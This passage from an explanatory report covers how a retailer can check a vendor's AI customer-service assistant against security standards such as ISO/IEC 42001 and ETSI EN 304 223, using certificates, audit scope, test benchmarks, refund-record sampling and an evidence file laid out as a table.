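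Independent bodies can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. NCSC-IE describes it as high-level guidance on governance, controls and documentation. An auditor might check that the vendor has made somebody responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, but doesn't show that a particular assistant gives the right returns deadline or that nobody can manipulate it into granting a refund.

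Vendors are more likely to offer older kinds of evidence. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's findings on whether a service company's controls worked over a period of months. Both help answer questions such as who at the vendor can read customers' conversations. But NCSC-IE compared the AI principles with the general security framework it recommends and concluded that such frameworks may need extra controls for AI. In its office example, staff check that the vendor's certificates are current, read the reports, and then examine the vendor's AI documentation separately.

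The retailer also has to read the scope statement, which lists the parts of the business that the auditor examined. A vendor could hold a genuine certificate for its data centre while a team that the certificate doesn't cover runs the chat product.

### A tested assistant can still be a bad one

Most provisions of EN 304 223 describe actions for companies to take, and none sets a maximum failure rate. If one vendor's assistant breaks the refund policy in 0.1% of test conversations before release and another's does so in 10%, both vendors have met the requirement to test, and their declarations of compliance could look identical.

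One provision does describe a result: it requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. But the standard doesn't define "withstand", and it states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

A single maximum failure rate for all companies would be hard to set, because an assistant that wrongly answers one question in 1,000 may be good enough for selling lampshades but not medicines. A standard can instead require each company to choose a limit and keep to it. EN 304 223 doesn't do this, but NCSC-IE comes close by asking whether an organisation set its benchmarks before testing and obtained formal approval against them. Setting the benchmark first stops a company from seeing a 10% failure rate and then deciding that 10% is acceptable, although it could still choose an easy target.

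Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, turns requirements into measurable criteria that companies monitor continuously, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. For example, the retailer could set a limit of one wrong returns deadline per 1,000 checked answers and have software alert staff when the assistant exceeds it. The result would still depend on how well somebody checked the answers.

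Process requirements are also useful in themselves, because several real failures began with lapses in routine system management. EN 304 223 requires an inventory of a system's parts and connections. With an up-to-date inventory, Salesforce might have noticed the expired web address behind ForcedLeak, and Drift's customers would have known immediately which of their systems the stolen tokens gave access to.

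### When the supplier is the only witness

A shop with five employees can ask a model supplier whether it follows the Code, but it can't inspect the supplier's computers and has little power to negotiate. For a small organisation in another of his cases, Sotiropoulos suggests asking providers for a simple self-assessment checklist. This is quick, but it doesn't provide independent evidence of compliance.

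The shop can take less on trust by testing the finished assistant itself, as with the two accounts. It can also keep the assistant away from customer records, so that a false statement about the supplier's access controls matters much less. For questions the shop can't test, such as who at the supplier reads the chats, an independent audit is the best substitute. The supplier pays for one audit and can show the report to thousands of customers.

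Product labels may eventually make compliance easier to check. ETSI's earlier standard for internet-connected consumer devices gained a companion specification with a common testing method. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* that such tests may help manufacturers obtain labels such as Germany's IT Security Label. EN 304 223 also refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, which ETSI describes as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. If a vendor claims that its assistant has been assessed against EN 304 223, the retailer should ask who did the assessment, by what method and on which version.

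### Standards and fast-moving products

Security standards can take longer to develop and adopt than a model stays available. The UK opened its consultation on the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in May 2024, and the deadline for adopting the European standard, EN 304 223, nationally came more than two years later. Developers had access to GPT-4.5 for less than five months. The European standard also has no separate rules for agents, although companies now let them issue refunds, and the NIST overlay that would cover agents has not been drafted.

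Much of the standard goes out of date slowly because it is general. The provision on permissions applies to an agent with a refund tool as well as to a chatbot that looks up orders. But because the wording "only as required for functionality" is so general, the retailer must decide whether an address tool should accept an address typed into the chat. The agencies' guidance on agents can supply such details, because the agencies can revise it without a vote by national standards bodies.

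Evidence of compliance goes out of date faster than the standard does. When it launched TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. If a supplier replaces an assistant's model in June, an audit report from March is weak evidence about the new version, so the retailer should label each report and test result with the versions it covers.

### The retailer's file

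The retailer can keep its evidence in one file, arranged by the questions that an outsider is likely to ask.

| Question | What the retailer should hold | What it could demand from its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| What can the assistant do? | A dated list of tools, data and permissions, with the worst possible result of each | A list of software components and subcontractors, including the model supplier |
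| Who accepted the risk? | A named manager's approval of each limit, such as £1,500 a day in automatic refunds | A written list of known weaknesses, including prompt injection |
| What has changed? | Every version of the instructions, tools and approved texts | Advance notice of model changes, and the history of the vendor's own prompts |
| Does it work? | The target for each test, the number of trials, the failures and the repairs | Results for the version on sale, with enough detail to repeat some of the tests |
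| Do the limits hold? | Logs of refused requests, capped refunds and clerks' approvals | Results of independent security tests, and proof that the vendor fixed the faults |
| What happens in an emergency? | The date of the last shutdown rehearsal and how many minutes it took | A contact who answers at night, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a way to revoke credentials |
| What have outsiders checked? | Notes on what each certificate or report leaves out | The certificate, its scope statement and the auditor's full report |

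The retailer should record the full number and version of any standard in its contracts, because standards are easy to confuse. Even the Irish guidance calls the European standard "EN 104 223" in its list of resources and links to the earlier specification.

An auditor can test the refund records by choosing 20 of last month's refunds at random and asking for the complete record of each. If one refund in ten lacks a proper record, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only one in 100 does, the chance falls to about 18%. A small sample is therefore likely to expose careless record-keeping but unlikely to include a single refund that somebody tried to hide. To catch such a refund, code can compare every payment with its approval each night and list any that don't match.

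Some vendors will refuse part of the list. EN 304 223 requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented model or component to write down why, assess the risk, add its own controls and share the explanation with users. The retailer can match the assistant's authority to the evidence the vendor provides. For example, if the vendor won't show how its product logs refunds, the retailer can leave the refund tool disconnected and still use the assistant to answer questions about opening hours.
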